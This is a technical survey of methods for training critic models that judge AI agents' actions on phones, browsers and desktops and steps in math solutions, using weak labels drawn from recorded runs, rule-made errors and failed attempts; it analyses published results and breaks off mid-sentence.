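# Training critics without human annotation from recorded runs, rule-made errors and a model's own confident failures

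## What a critic learns and where its labels can come from

A critic, also called a verifier or reward model, is a model that judges whether another AI system's output is right. The system it judges, called the policy, might answer questions, write code or operate a phone. Researchers train a critic much like any other classifier, on many right and wrong outputs, each labelled with the correct verdict.

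Human annotators are the obvious source of those verdicts, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another on long tasks. A growing body of work instead gets the verdicts from recordings of tasks that somebody has already done, from mistakes that a fixed rule creates, or from the policy's own failed attempts. Such verdicts are weak labels, meaning that a rule, an outcome or another model produces them instead of a person, and some of them are bound to be wrong. Most of the direct evidence on how well they work comes from agents that operate phones, browsers and desktops, and from step-by-step mathematics.

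### One proposed tap

*Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone agent told to buy a solid black sweater. The product page is open and the agent is about to tap something. "Buy Now" is the best choice. "Add to Cart" also works but takes an extra step. The cart icon is related to shopping but does not advance the purchase, and "Back" is unrelated to the task. A critic's job is to tell these actions apart before the agent taps, because many actions on a phone are irreversible.

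In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) give their critic the goal, the history of earlier screens and actions, the current screenshot, and the proposed action. The critic outputs a short written reason and a Yes or No. In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a critic that outputs only one word, "correct" or "wrong", and the probability of that word also serves as a score. They argue that long reasoning slows this kind of judgement and can make it worse.

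Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, favor critics that write explanations over critics that only give scores. If all the candidate taps are bad, low scores don't help the policy find a better one, whereas an explanation may. They also point out a problem that affects both kinds of critic. An agent's proposal usually has two parts, a sentence of intention ("tap Buy Now") and a pair of pixel coordinates. A critic that relies on the sentence will approve a sensible intention even when the coordinates are wrong. To prevent this, they draw a marker on the screenshot at the exact coordinates and hide the sentence in 30% of the training samples.

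All of these verdicts judge a single step, so they are called step labels. A critic can also judge a whole trajectory, the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and its verdict is then called an outcome label. In *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), one critic looks at the screen before and after each action to judge that step, and a second combines those findings into a judgement of the whole trajectory.

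A verdict on a whole run can't replace verdicts on its steps, or the other way around. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) marked bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. Knowing that a forty-step run failed therefore tells us very little about whether step seven was correct. The paper calls success and step correctness "orthogonal", which is probably too strong, since a run made only of good steps should seldom fail.

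A critic can judge one candidate alone (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). Wu and colleagues chose the pointwise form because a pairwise critic has to prefer one of two taps even when both are useless. But a pointwise critic needs an absolute standard of right and wrong, which can be awkward, as the "Add to Cart" case shows.

### The training objective

The standard objective for a pointwise critic is binary cross-entropy. In the form that Wang and colleagues use for their phone critic, it is

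L = −(1/K) Σₖ [ jₖ log pₖ + (1 − jₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ]

K is the number of training examples, indexed by k. The label jₖ is 1 if the action in example k is right and 0 if it is wrong. pₖ is the probability that the critic gives to the word "correct", given the screenshot, instruction, history and proposed action. The logarithm is natural, and training adjusts the critic's parameters to make L small. Only one of the two terms in the brackets is non-zero for each example. A right tap adds about 0.11 to the sum if the critic scores it at 0.9, and about 2.3 if the critic scores it at 0.1.

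The critic's output is p = σ(s), where s is its raw score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a wrong example, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to s is p. A wrong tap with p = 0.02 therefore hardly changes the critic, while the slope for one with p = 0.95 is almost fifty times as large.

That ratio explains much of the interest in hard negatives, which are wrong examples that resemble right ones so closely that a critic tends to accept them. The critic stops learning from "Back" early in training but may keep learning from the cart icon for a long time. The decision boundary is the line in the space of possible steps where the critic's verdict changes from right to wrong, and the hope is that training on hard negatives moves this line to the correct place.

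The same arithmetic works against a critic when its labels are wrong. If "Add to Cart" is wrongly labeled 0 and the critic correctly gives it a high score, the push is just as strong but in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Binary*, Sun and colleagues object to binary labels mainly because the slope depends only on the example's own score, so a valid detour and a plausible mistake are treated the same way.

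### Uses of a critic

The most common use of a critic is best-of-N, which samples N candidates from the policy and keeps the one the critic scores highest. In *GAIA*, the agent proposes eight actions, and the system discards those the critic calls wrong and takes the highest-scoring one left. If the critic calls all eight wrong, the system takes the first proposal. A simpler variant checks one action at a time. Wu and colleagues let an agent try again, up to three times, whenever their critic answered No, and the agent's success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. With the general-purpose model GPT-4o as the critic, the agent tended to do worse than with no critic.

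A critic can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a score on its own actions. One experiment in *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) gave the policy a reward of 1 for each action the critic accepted and 0 for each it rejected. It compared this with a perfect reward based on the known right action. The perfect reward gave the best results, after 200 training steps. The policy with the critic's reward was still improving at 375 steps, when 63.8% of its actions matched the reference exactly.

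The third use is cleaning training data. Wu and colleagues collected 10,000 samples from phone agents, then trained one copy of a model on all of them and another on only the samples their critic approved. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the copy trained on all the samples succeeded on 12.07% of tasks and the copy trained on the approved samples on 15.52%. That is a difference of four tasks, so it is weak evidence that the filtering helped.

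Critics that judge whole attempts serve the same purposes. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a critic for coding agents and used it to pick the best of eight attempts, choose training data, and stop sampling once an attempt looked good enough.

### Why labels are scarce

Judging a long attempt takes time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the human time spent labelling 1,019 computer-use trajectories at roughly 800 hours, with three annotators for each trajectory and senior reviewers for the disputed ones. That is about 47 minutes of work per trajectory for a single pass-or-fail verdict plus some finer grades. *Counsel* (2026) reports that annotators spent 20 minutes per trajectory on a customer-service benchmark and 30 on a data-analysis one, checking suspected errors that a model had already flagged.

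More hours of annotation would not settle everything, because people do not reliably agree on where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students to find the earliest decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two students marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), models that judge computer-use runs consistently agreed less with people about a run's process than about its outcome, which the paper attributes to process being more subjective. Human step labels on long tasks are therefore noisy too, and it is a mistake to compare weak labels with those of an imaginary perfect annotator.

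Everyday use supplies few of the missing labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues gathered about 150,000 pieces of work that coding agents had done for real users. They could tell how much of the agent's code survived into the final version for only 4% of them, and whether the project accepted the change for only 6%.

Labels for incorrect steps are also scarce. The large public datasets of phone and computer use consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and *OpenCUA* (2025) notes that earlier projects required their annotators to get every step right. Demonstrations with almost no errors make sense for training a policy to imitate, but they are close to useless on their own for training a critic. If every label is 1, the formula above gives a loss of zero for a critic that answers "correct" to everything.

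Agents' own runs contain many mistakes, but they are unlabeled. Wu and colleagues point out that a successful run may contain many redundant steps, and that it is very hard to tell which step caused a failure. Copying a run's outcome onto each of its steps therefore produces poor step labels.

### From final answers to step labels

Mathematics had a partial way around this early on, because a program can check a final answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 7,500 school-level problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether it reached the right number. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without anybody reading one. They trained a critic on these solutions and used it at test time to pick the best of 100 new ones. A model with 6 billion parameters plus such a critic slightly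 outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters and no critic. They used squared error as the loss after also trying cross-entropy and finding a negligible difference. This kind of critic has since become known as an outcome-supervised reward model, the name used in *V-STaR* (2024).

Cobbe and colleagues also found two problems that persist in the field. First, some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and the check labels them correct. Each flawed step in such a solution becomes a false acceptance, a wrong step labelled correct. The opposite error, a correct step labelled wrong, is a false rejection. Second, performance rose with the number of candidates only up to about 400, then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the critic scores highly.

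Two years later OpenAI took the expensive approach of paying people to label steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening test. In the main phase, they stopped labelling each solution after its first wrong step. The resulting critic picked a correct solution for 78.2% of held-out problems and beat a critic trained on final-answer labels at every number of candidate solutions tested.

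The two critics in that comparison had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated it on a smaller scale with identical solutions. Step labels again gave better results. This time the large critic supplied the labels, because having people do it cost too much.

### Substitutes for human labels

The three substitutes would each treat the sweater page differently. With a recorded trajectory, the label comes from comparing a tap with what somebody did when they carried out the task. They tapped "Buy Now", so that tap counts as right and a different one counts as wrong. A rule-made negative is a correct example made wrong by a fixed rule, for instance by moving the recorded tap to another button. The last substitute uses rollouts, which are fresh attempts (or the rest of an attempt) sampled from the policy, and an automatic check separates the failures from the successes.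 In mathematics, a variant called continuation labelling grades a single step by how many rollouts from that point succeed.

These methods can be combined. *Beyond Binary* uses the recorded action as the right answer and the other buttons and links on the screen as wrong ones, and a second training stage adds rollouts that failed even though the policy had been confident in them.

"Confident failure" has two meanings, which papers do not always distinguish. A failure is policy-confident if the policy gave the wrong attempt a high probability, the sense used in *Beyond Binary*. It is critic-confident if an earlier critic gave the wrong attempt a high score. Lightman and colleagues used the second sense when choosing "convincing wrong-answer" solutions to show their labellers. The second training round in *GAIA* is close to this sense because it adds actions sampled under the first critic's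 guidance, including errors that critic missed.

The policy and the critic can be confident in different mistakes. A policy may be almost certain that it should tap the cart icon when the critic already scores that tap at 0.05, so the critic has little to learn from the example. The critic may also give a high score to an odd tap that the policy proposes only once in a hundred tries. That error hardly matters when the critic picks from two candidates, but it matters a great deal with four hundred, because the tap is then likely to be among them. The p in the loss is the critic's probability, so only a critic-confident failure is sure to produce a large update, at least while the new critic still resembles the earlier one. Training on policy-confident failures therefore relies on the assumption that whatever misleads the policy also misleads the critic. This is plausible in *Beyond Binary*,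 where both models come from the Qwen2.5-VL family, but less clearly justified when the models come from different families.

"Without human annotation" usually means that nobody produced new labels for the critic, but its training may still depend on a good deal of other human work. Sun and colleagues accurately report zero additional annotation for the critic in *Beyond Binary*, but part of its training data is AndroidControl, for which 20 annotators demonstrated tasks across 833 apps, according to *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024). Cobbe and colleagues needed no one to grade solutions, but people had written the problems and the answers. *OSReward* used no new human labels for its training corpus of about 100,000 judgements, but its study of the 1,019 human-labelled trajectories guided each choice of method.

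*ScalePRM* (2025) goes further and aims to label steps with neither human annotation nor an answer key, by having a model verify solutions. Checking final answers works only for problems with known answers, and comparing against recordings works only for apps that someone has demonstrated. A method that needs neither answers nor recordings avoids these limits, but nothing outside the models catches a mistake that they share.

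## Labels taken from recorded trajectories

For each step, a recorded trajectory contains the action and the screens before and after it. Most recordings also come with a verdict on the whole run, from a program that checks the final state or from a judging model. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) turns such recordings into labelled steps with three rules. Every step of a successful run counts as right. In a failed run, every step after the estimated point of divergence, where the run left the path to success, counts as wrong. Each of these steps also gets a progress score based on its position in the run.

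The procedure depends on the run's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based checker with a judging model on about 1,000 computer-use runs. Their verdicts differed on 71 runs, and people who re-examined those runs blind agreed with the model more often than with the checker. A rule can't list every valid way of finishing a task, so it fails some runs that a person would pass.

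### Right steps in failed runs, wrong steps in successful ones

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the quality of a step differs from the outcome of its run. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect, and two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

| Tasks | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
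|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several lookups) | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA (web research) | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 47.3% |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 3.8% | 64.3% |

Labeling every step of a successful run correct is therefore a tolerable approximation, but labeling every step of a failed run incorrect is a bad one, and on BFCL it would mislabel nearly two-thirds of those steps. The true share of correct steps in failed runs may be even higher, because the annotators also marked a step incorrect if it depended on an earlier mistake.

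A failed run can contain good steps, as an example in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) shows. The agent had to turn on Do Not Track in Chrome. It opened the settings and then the privacy page, as any successful run might, but later declared the task done without changing the setting.

The percentages also depend on what counts as wrong. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of difficult computer-use runs, in which people marked about 500 of more than 5,000 steps as errors. *ComputerSD* (2026) had a model grade 34,188 steps from an agent that succeeded in 43.4% of its runs, and the model marked 59.9% of the steps as incorrect. It had been instructed to reject repeated and ineffective actions, even harmless ones. The agents and tasks differed too, but much of the gap probably comes from the stricter standard.

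The wrong steps in successful runs are mostly ones that the agent recovered from. *CodeTracer* (2026) lists examples in its annotation guidelines for successful coding runs, including redundant steps, such as rereading a file, and failed attempts that the agent later undid, such as a bad patch it overwrote. Teaching a critic to accept a reread file does little harm, but a bad patch labeled "right" is a worse training example because it is a real and plausible mistake.

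For this reason, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid training on whole runs in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They use two critics to remove wrong steps from both successful and failed runs, and those critics agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. This is a good way to train a policy, but it requires a decent critic to begin with.

### Finding the point of divergence

The usual way to find where a failed run went wrong is to compare it with a successful run of the same task, preferably the most similar one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) calls the last state the two runs share the bifurcation point. The action the failed run took from there is the first candidate for the mistake. Among the web agents in that paper, this action was most often a click that opened an item's page, usually the wrong one.

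Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Voyager*, find such points for phone agents by comparing screenshots. They cut off the status bar, shrink each screenshot to a small grey image, and compute the structural similarity (SSIM) of pairs of images, a score that reaches 1 when they are identical. Two screens count as the same if their score passes a threshold. The algorithm then goes through the failed run step by step:

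1. If some step of the successful run starts from the same screen and leads to the same next screen, the runs are still together and the algorithm moves on.
2. If the starting screens match but the next screens differ, the step is a fork.
3. If several successful steps qualify, the algorithm picks the one with the most similar screen. Later failed steps can match only that step or later ones, which keeps events in order.

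A failed run can diverge from a successful one without making a mistake at that step. In one task, a browser maze, both runs were in the same place at step 12. The failed run pressed "Right", into a wall, which was clearly a mistake, and the successful run pressed "Down". In another task, the agent had to turn Bluetooth off, and the runs diverged on the first screen. The failed run swiped up to look for the settings app, while the successful one swiped down to the quick settings. Lin and colleagues call the upward swipe incorrect, but the settings app normally has a Bluetooth switch too, so the mistake may have come later.

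Screenshots also don't always show whether two runs are in the same state. An animation, a blinking cursor or a notification can change the screenshot without changing the state, and the page can look the same in both runs even though one basket already holds the wrong sweater.

*RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses more evidence for web agents, comparing page addresses, visible page elements, the agent's notes and the fraction of each run completed. This comparison makes up half of a fork's score. A quarter depends on how much the two actions differ, and the last quarter on whether nearby steps show the type of failure that a judging model assigned to the run. The method searches backwards from the end for the last convincing fork. This is a sensible choice because, if a failed run was truly in the same state as a successful one, the task could still be completed from there, so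 no earlier step can have made that impossible.

Both methods helped train policies. Lin and colleagues taught their agent the successful run's action at each fork, and its success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 73.2% to 81.0%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that used only run outcomes levelled off at about 76%. Liu and colleagues found that training on about 4,500 selected steps beat training on the full set by 2.0 to 5.7 percentage points on three web benchmarks. Forks therefore seem to mark steps worth learning from. But both methods use only the successful run's action as a training target. A critic also needs the failed run's action, labelled "wrong", and neither group tested whether that label is correct.

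### A twelve-step failure

Suppose an agent takes 12 steps and fails its task. Steps 1 to 6 are correct, but at step 7 the agent opens the wrong item, and it continues from that page through step 12.

| Labelling rule | Steps labelled wrong | Right steps labelled wrong | Wrong steps labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is wrong | 1–12 | 6 | 0 |
| Divergence estimated exactly | 7–12 | 0 | 0 |
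| Divergence estimated two steps early | 5–12 | 2 | 0 |
| Divergence estimated two steps late | 9–12 | 0 | 2 |

An estimate that is off by two steps still gives far better labels than marking the whole run wrong. The late estimate is arguably worse than the early one because it labels the decisive mistake as right, though that row assumes that steps before the estimated divergence count as right. If all positives come from successful runs, as Qian describes, a late estimate only discards steps 7 and 8. Losing step 7 still matters, because it is probably the most instructive negative in the run. It starts from a screen where nothing has gone wrong yet, whereas the later steps start from a visibly wrong page.

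The decisive error in a failed run typically comes around the middle. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) covers seven sets of failed runs by teams of question-answering agents. On average, the runs lasted 10.1 turns and the decisive error came at turn 4.7.

In real runs, agents often recover from a mistake, and they may then make another. Suppose the agent in the example notices its mistake, goes back at step 9, and makes a new error at step 11. Steps 9 and 10 are right, but labels based on even an exact estimate of the first error mark them as wrong. Bu and colleagues let agents take over desktop tasks right after the mistake that had ruined an earlier run. One system, which combined GPT 5.1 with a smaller model, completed 55.8% of the tasks, compared with 29.1% when it took over five steps later.

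It is also unclear how well anyone can identify the first error. Two annotators for *CUADebug* (2026) chose the same root-cause step in 85.8% of 204 failed desktop runs. The students who marked the much longer runs of *LongRCA Bench* agreed far less often. Even when annotators agree, they may not have found the step that caused the failure.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked this for 47 failed coding runs in which four language models had marked the first mistake. They restarted the agent many times from intermediate steps and measured how often it succeeded. At 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the models' 162 labels matched the step where it fell most. A human annotator had also marked steps, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested. About two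 thirds of the models' labels belonged to runs in which the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step responsible for half the loss. Any single divergence point in such a run is partly arbitrary. These labels came from reading the runs, so aligning a failed run with a successful one might work better.

### Progress scores

For step t of a successful run with T steps, Qian sets the progress label to

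y = (t + 1)/T

With t counted from 0, the steps of a ten-step run get 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After the divergence point of a failed run, the label is

y = −k/K

If k counts the steps since the divergence and K is their total, steps 7 to 12 of the example get −1/6, −2/6 and so on down to −1. These labels are more sensitive than the right-or-wrong labels to a bad estimate of the divergence point. If the estimate is two steps early, K becomes 8, step 7 gets −3/8 instead of −1/6, and every label from step 5 to step 11 is wrong.

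Under this formula every failed run also ends at −1, whatever it did after going wrong. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) instead counts the erroneous steps after a run leaves the successful path. It compares two failed runs that left the path at the same point, and treats the one that continued with useless actions as a more severe failure than the one that stopped there.

*ProgRM* (2025) points out that the formula for successful runs gives equal credit to every step, including exploration and actions that bring the task no closer to completion. It therefore groups similar successful runs of the same task and extracts their longest common subsequence, which it uses as a recipe. This is the longest list of actions that appears in all of the runs in the same order, with other actions allowed in between. A step that matches position κ in a recipe of length |L| has progress κ/|L|, and a step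 that matches nothing keeps the value of the last matching step.

In a successful ten-step run, steps 4 and 5 might be idle scrolling while the other eight form the recipe. Labeling by position gives the two scrolls 0.4 and 0.5, whereas labeling by recipe keeps both at 3/8, the value of step 3. The recipe method can also give a failed run credit for the part of the recipe it completed. However, it needs several successful runs of each task, and an unnecessary habit that they all share will count as progress.

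On tasks in a phone app, a critic trained on recipe labels was right 90.7% of the time about whether a run had succeeded, compared with 73.3% for a critic trained on run outcomes. The outcome-trained critic's most common error was accepting a failed run as a success, which it did in 22% of all the runs it judged. But the more accurate critic barely improved the policy. The agent trained with it succeeded on 59.3% of 150 test tasks, and the agent trained with the other critic succeeded on 58.7%, a difference of one task.

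### VisCritic's data and results

Qian's critic receives screenshots from before and after an action, so it evaluates what the action did instead of approving it in advance. One image encoder processes both screenshots, and the critic uses the difference between them, along with the action and the instruction, to output the probability that the action succeeded, a progress score, and an error type.

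The training set has about 202,000 samples from three existing collections of web and phone tasks, with roughly 1.6 wrong samples for each right one. The right samples are steps of successful runs. The wrong ones come from four sources:

- a real pair of screens with the action swapped for a random one from the same run
- a real screen and action with the next screen swapped for one from another run
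- steps that changed almost nothing, with a similarity above 0.98 between the two screens
- steps of failed runs after the estimated divergence

Only the last source depends on run outcomes. Both kinds of swap are errors made by rule, which *OS-Oracle* also uses. The no-change rule will sometimes reject a successful action, such as a tap that raises a counter from 3 to 4, because very few pixels change. Qian lists such small changes among the difficult cases for the critic.

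Each sample's source determines its error-type label, and these labels matched hand-made ones in 81.4% of 500 cases. This comparison did not measure how often the divergence estimate marks a correct step as wrong.

In the tests, an agent could retry or recover whenever the critic gave its last action a success probability below 0.5. With the critic, the strongest of four agents improved its average score on four interactive benchmarks from 27.2% to 32.6%, compared with 31.0% with the best competing critic. The training data included nothing from two of those benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. The competing critic was slightly ahead on OSWorld, at 17.4% against 17.1%.

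The AndroidWorld result is weak evidence that the new critic is better than the best competitor. Its lead, 29.8% against 28.2% on 34 tasks, is about half a task on average over three runs. Qian gives p ≈ 0.08 for this comparison, above the customary limit of 0.05.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the labels. A critic that used the same language model but read descriptions of the expected change scored 66.2% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, while the screenshot critic scored 84.6%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the screenshots. The main text reports tests that remove parts of the model one at a time, but none that removes one of the four kinds of negative example, so it doesn't show whether the failed runs helped. Training without the progress and error-type outputs lowered performance by 0.7 points on the same 34 tasks, equivalent to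 about a quarter of one task.

### Traces of people working with coding agents

Recordings of everyday use rarely include a second, successful run of the same task to align with the first. Wang and colleagues trained their critic for coding agents on such recordings, so they needed other labels. They cut each conversation into segments that run from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished. Some segments could be linked to a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project, and could be labeled by whether the project accepted the proposal. But every segment linked to the same pull request then gets the same label, which repeats the problem of copying a run's outcome onto its steps.

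Their finer label is code survival, the fraction of the lines a segment contributed that remain in the final version. Because very few segments have either label, they added 24 features that can be read from the trace itself, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, or a user asking the agent to undo its work. OpenAI's o3 model marked these features for every segment, with the user's next message included in its input when there was one. The critic learns to predict the features for every segment, but success only for labelled segments. No annotator is involved, but users' corrections and complaints are still human judgements.

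The experiments measure prediction by AUC, the probability that the critic scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks with automatic tests scored 0.45 to 0.48 on real work. With real data, adding the 24 features raised the best critic's AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 for code survival but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 for accepted pull requests.

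The features helped more in choosing between attempts. On 148 programming tasks where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the critic picked a successful one 73.8% of the time. Without the features the figure was 63.6%, and random choice gave 57.9%. This critic counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived. A version that predicted the surviving fraction directly scored 45.6%, worse than random choice, so the method's performance depends on how it uses a single label.

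Wang and colleagues also tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5, which took 1.35 attempts on average. They report a gain of 17.7 points over random choice. This is surprisingly large, because it exceeds the 15.9 points gained by comparing all eight attempts, even though an average of 1.35 means that the system kept the first attempt at least 65% of the time.

A coding agent trained on real segments selected by the critic solved 239 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 231 after training on random segments and 233 with no extra training. Selecting segments whose code had actually survived, instead of relying on the critic's predictions, raised the total to 252.

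## Wrong examples made by rule

Rule-made negatives don't require searching a failed run for the step that went wrong, because the rule inserts the error at a known step. The label is correct if the original step was right and the change makes it wrong, though the second condition is harder to guarantee.

### Four ways to spoil a recorded step

For *OS-Oracle*, Wu and colleagues took recorded steps from seven public datasets of phone, web and desktop use and altered them to imitate four common mistakes. The last column of the table gives cases in which the altered action would still be correct.

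| Mistake | Alteration | When the label would be false |
|---|---|---|
| Failed operation: the agent misses a small change on the screen | Type before clicking on the text field, repeat a click, or add a pointless scroll | The field was already active, the button needs two clicks, or scrolling loads more content |
| Missed recovery: the agent doesn't leave an unexpected page | Insert a step from another run, then count every action except Back as wrong | The page is on another valid route, or has another way out |
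| Mistimed ending | Add actions to a finished run, or cut a run short and declare the task done | The last recorded steps were unnecessary |
| Wrong element | Move the click to another element on the same screen | The other element also works |

Missed recovery relies on the strongest assumption, that a step borrowed from another run is a mistake the agent should undo by going back. The method searches for other runs with a very similar screen, picks one at random, and inserts its next step as if the agent had just taken it. Suppose the agent is looking at search results for a black sweater, and the inserted step filters them by color. Tapping the sweater on the filtered page is still a good action, but the rule labels it wrong. Many desktop programs also don't have a Back button.

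For the wrong-element family, a detection program finds every interactive element on the screen. If the recording includes the phone's own list of elements, the method keeps only detected boxes that closely match a listed one, meaning that the area the two boxes share exceeds 0.7 of the area they cover together. It then samples at most one element from each quarter of the screen. This gives varied negatives, but many will be as easy to spot as "Back" on the sweater page, and the harder ones may include "Add to Cart", which isn't clearly wrong.

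GPT-4o then wrote a short reason for each verdict. For the negatives, its prompt included the type and cause of the error. Wu and colleagues discarded every sample where GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with the label, which left 162,760 positives and 150,667 negatives, 58% of them from phones.

This filter probably removes some false labels, but GPT-4o had been told what the error was, so its agreement is weak confirmation. The filter also discards any negative that GPT-4o still rated as correct. The label may have been false, or the mistake may have been unusually convincing and therefore one the critic needed to train on. The paper doesn't report how many samples the filter removed.

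*FormalRx* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often deliberate errors don't come out as intended. Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors into correct translations of mathematics into formal code, and a second model checked the results. The check removed roughly 6% of the altered translations that compiled, leaving 52,521 of about 56,000. A fixed rule that can't read the screen probably fails more often.

### A test on real mistakes

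Wu and colleagues also built OS-Critic Bench, a test of 738 proposed actions, half right and half wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed the actions, and human experts judged each one, accepting actions that differed from the recording if they still advanced the task. Because the wrong actions are an agent's real mistakes, the benchmark is a good test of whether training on artificial errors carries over to real ones.

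The most informative experiment compared two sources of negatives. Both critics started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on the same 50,000 positives. One also trained on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong, and the other on 50,000 rule-made negatives.

The paper reports accuracy and F1. If F1 treats "right" as the positive class, as is usual, readers can calculate from these two scores how many right actions each critic accepted and how many wrong ones it rejected.

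| Critic | Accuracy | Right actions accepted (of 369) | Wrong actions rejected (of 369) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.27% | 302 | 128 |
| Trained with GPT-4o's negatives | 55.42% | 339 | 70 |
| Trained with rule-made negatives | 60.03% | 334 | 109 |
| Full dataset, supervised training only | 63.14% | 341 | 125 |
| Full dataset, plus reinforcement learning | 68.02% | 316 | 186 |

Training on the rule-made negatives clearly worked better than training on GPT-4o's, by 34 test items. It beat the base model by only 13 items, about the standard error for a single score on a test this small.

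The counts are less encouraging than the accuracies, because training with 50,000 rule-made negatives made the critic slightly worse at catching real mistakes. All of its improvement came from accepting more right actions. Supervised training on the full dataset didn't change this. Only the reinforcement learning stage raised the number of rejected mistakes well above the base model's, and the critic still missed about half of the mistakes. That stage used the same samples and rewarded the critic mainly for correct verdicts. GPT-5 had almost the same accuracy, 68.16%, but rejected 254 wrong actions and accepted only 249 right ones.

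It is also hard to say why the rule-made negatives trained a better critic than GPT-4o's did, since the two sets differ in both realism and label noise. GPT-4o scored only 62.2% on OS-Critic Bench, and by the same arithmetic about a third of the actions it rejected there were right. If its training labels were equally bad, they would probably have hurt the critic however realistic the actions were. The experiment therefore suggests that fairly clean artificial errors are better for training than very noisy natural ones. Testing whether they are as good as natural errors with clean labels would require a third critic, trained on real mistakes that people had checked.

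The finished critic helped some agents more than others. When it screened the actions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the agent's success rate rose from 5.0% to 11.6% on OSWorld and from 22.4% to 31.9% on AndroidWorld, according to the paper's supplement. With GPT-4o as the critic, the rates were 4.7% and 24.0%, so the chance to try again explains little of the gain. Wu and colleagues attribute the much smaller gains with their main agent, UI-TARS, to its difficulty in following feedback.

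### Later steps as negatives in mathematics

In mathematics, a wrong example can consist entirely of correct statements. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, present PRISM, a training method that takes a later step from a solution and uses it as a negative example of the next step at an earlier point. Suppose a solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 first factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) and then states that x is 2 or 3. At the start, factoring is the right next step, and the final answer serves as the wrong one because it comes too early, even though it is true and relevant.

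Agrawal and colleagues chose this method after considering three simpler sources of wrong examples. Random steps from other problems are unrelated to the current one, so they are too easy to reject. Synthetic alterations may leave superficial traces that the critic can exploit. Wrong steps written by a model require extra generation, filtering or human checking.

PRISM trains on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, with the loss

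L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the critic's score for the right next step, r⁻ is its score for the negative, and σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. This suits premature steps, because the critic doesn't have to call a true statement false, only to rank it below the proper next step.

Some of these labels are still doubtful, because a competent solver may go straight to the roots, and two independent calculations can be done in either order. Later steps also state final answers more often, so a critic could learn to distrust any early answer without checking what is missing.

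The method needs no new human labels, but it starts from the human-labelled PRM800K, which supplied about 26,000 pairs. Later steps brought the total to roughly 220,000. Agrawal and colleagues then removed the critic-confident failures, meaning every pair in which the existing critic preferred the negative, because they considered such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. The final training stages used 132,000 pairs.

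On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step reasoning, the results were as follows. The last column is the benchmark's overall score.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| 12,000 pairs without later steps, pairwise loss | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs' worth of data with later steps, ordinary loss | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
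| 132,000 pairs with later steps, pairwise loss | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The full method greatly reduced false acceptances but nearly tripled false rejections. The later steps added only 0.7 points to the overall score. Those steps also increased the number of pairs elevenfold, and no run added the same number of pairs of another kind, so the effect of the steps can't be separated from the effect of having more pairs.

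On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, F1 barely changed on the two easier sets of problems and fell on the two harder ones, for instance from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. These results, reported in the appendix, don't support the abstract's claim that F1 improved on ProcessBench too.

Agrawal and colleagues defend the trade by arguing that false acceptances do more harm in best-of-N. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, α the critic's false acceptance rate and β its false rejection rate. If the critic gives only yes-or-no verdicts and N is large, the chance of picking a right candidate approaches

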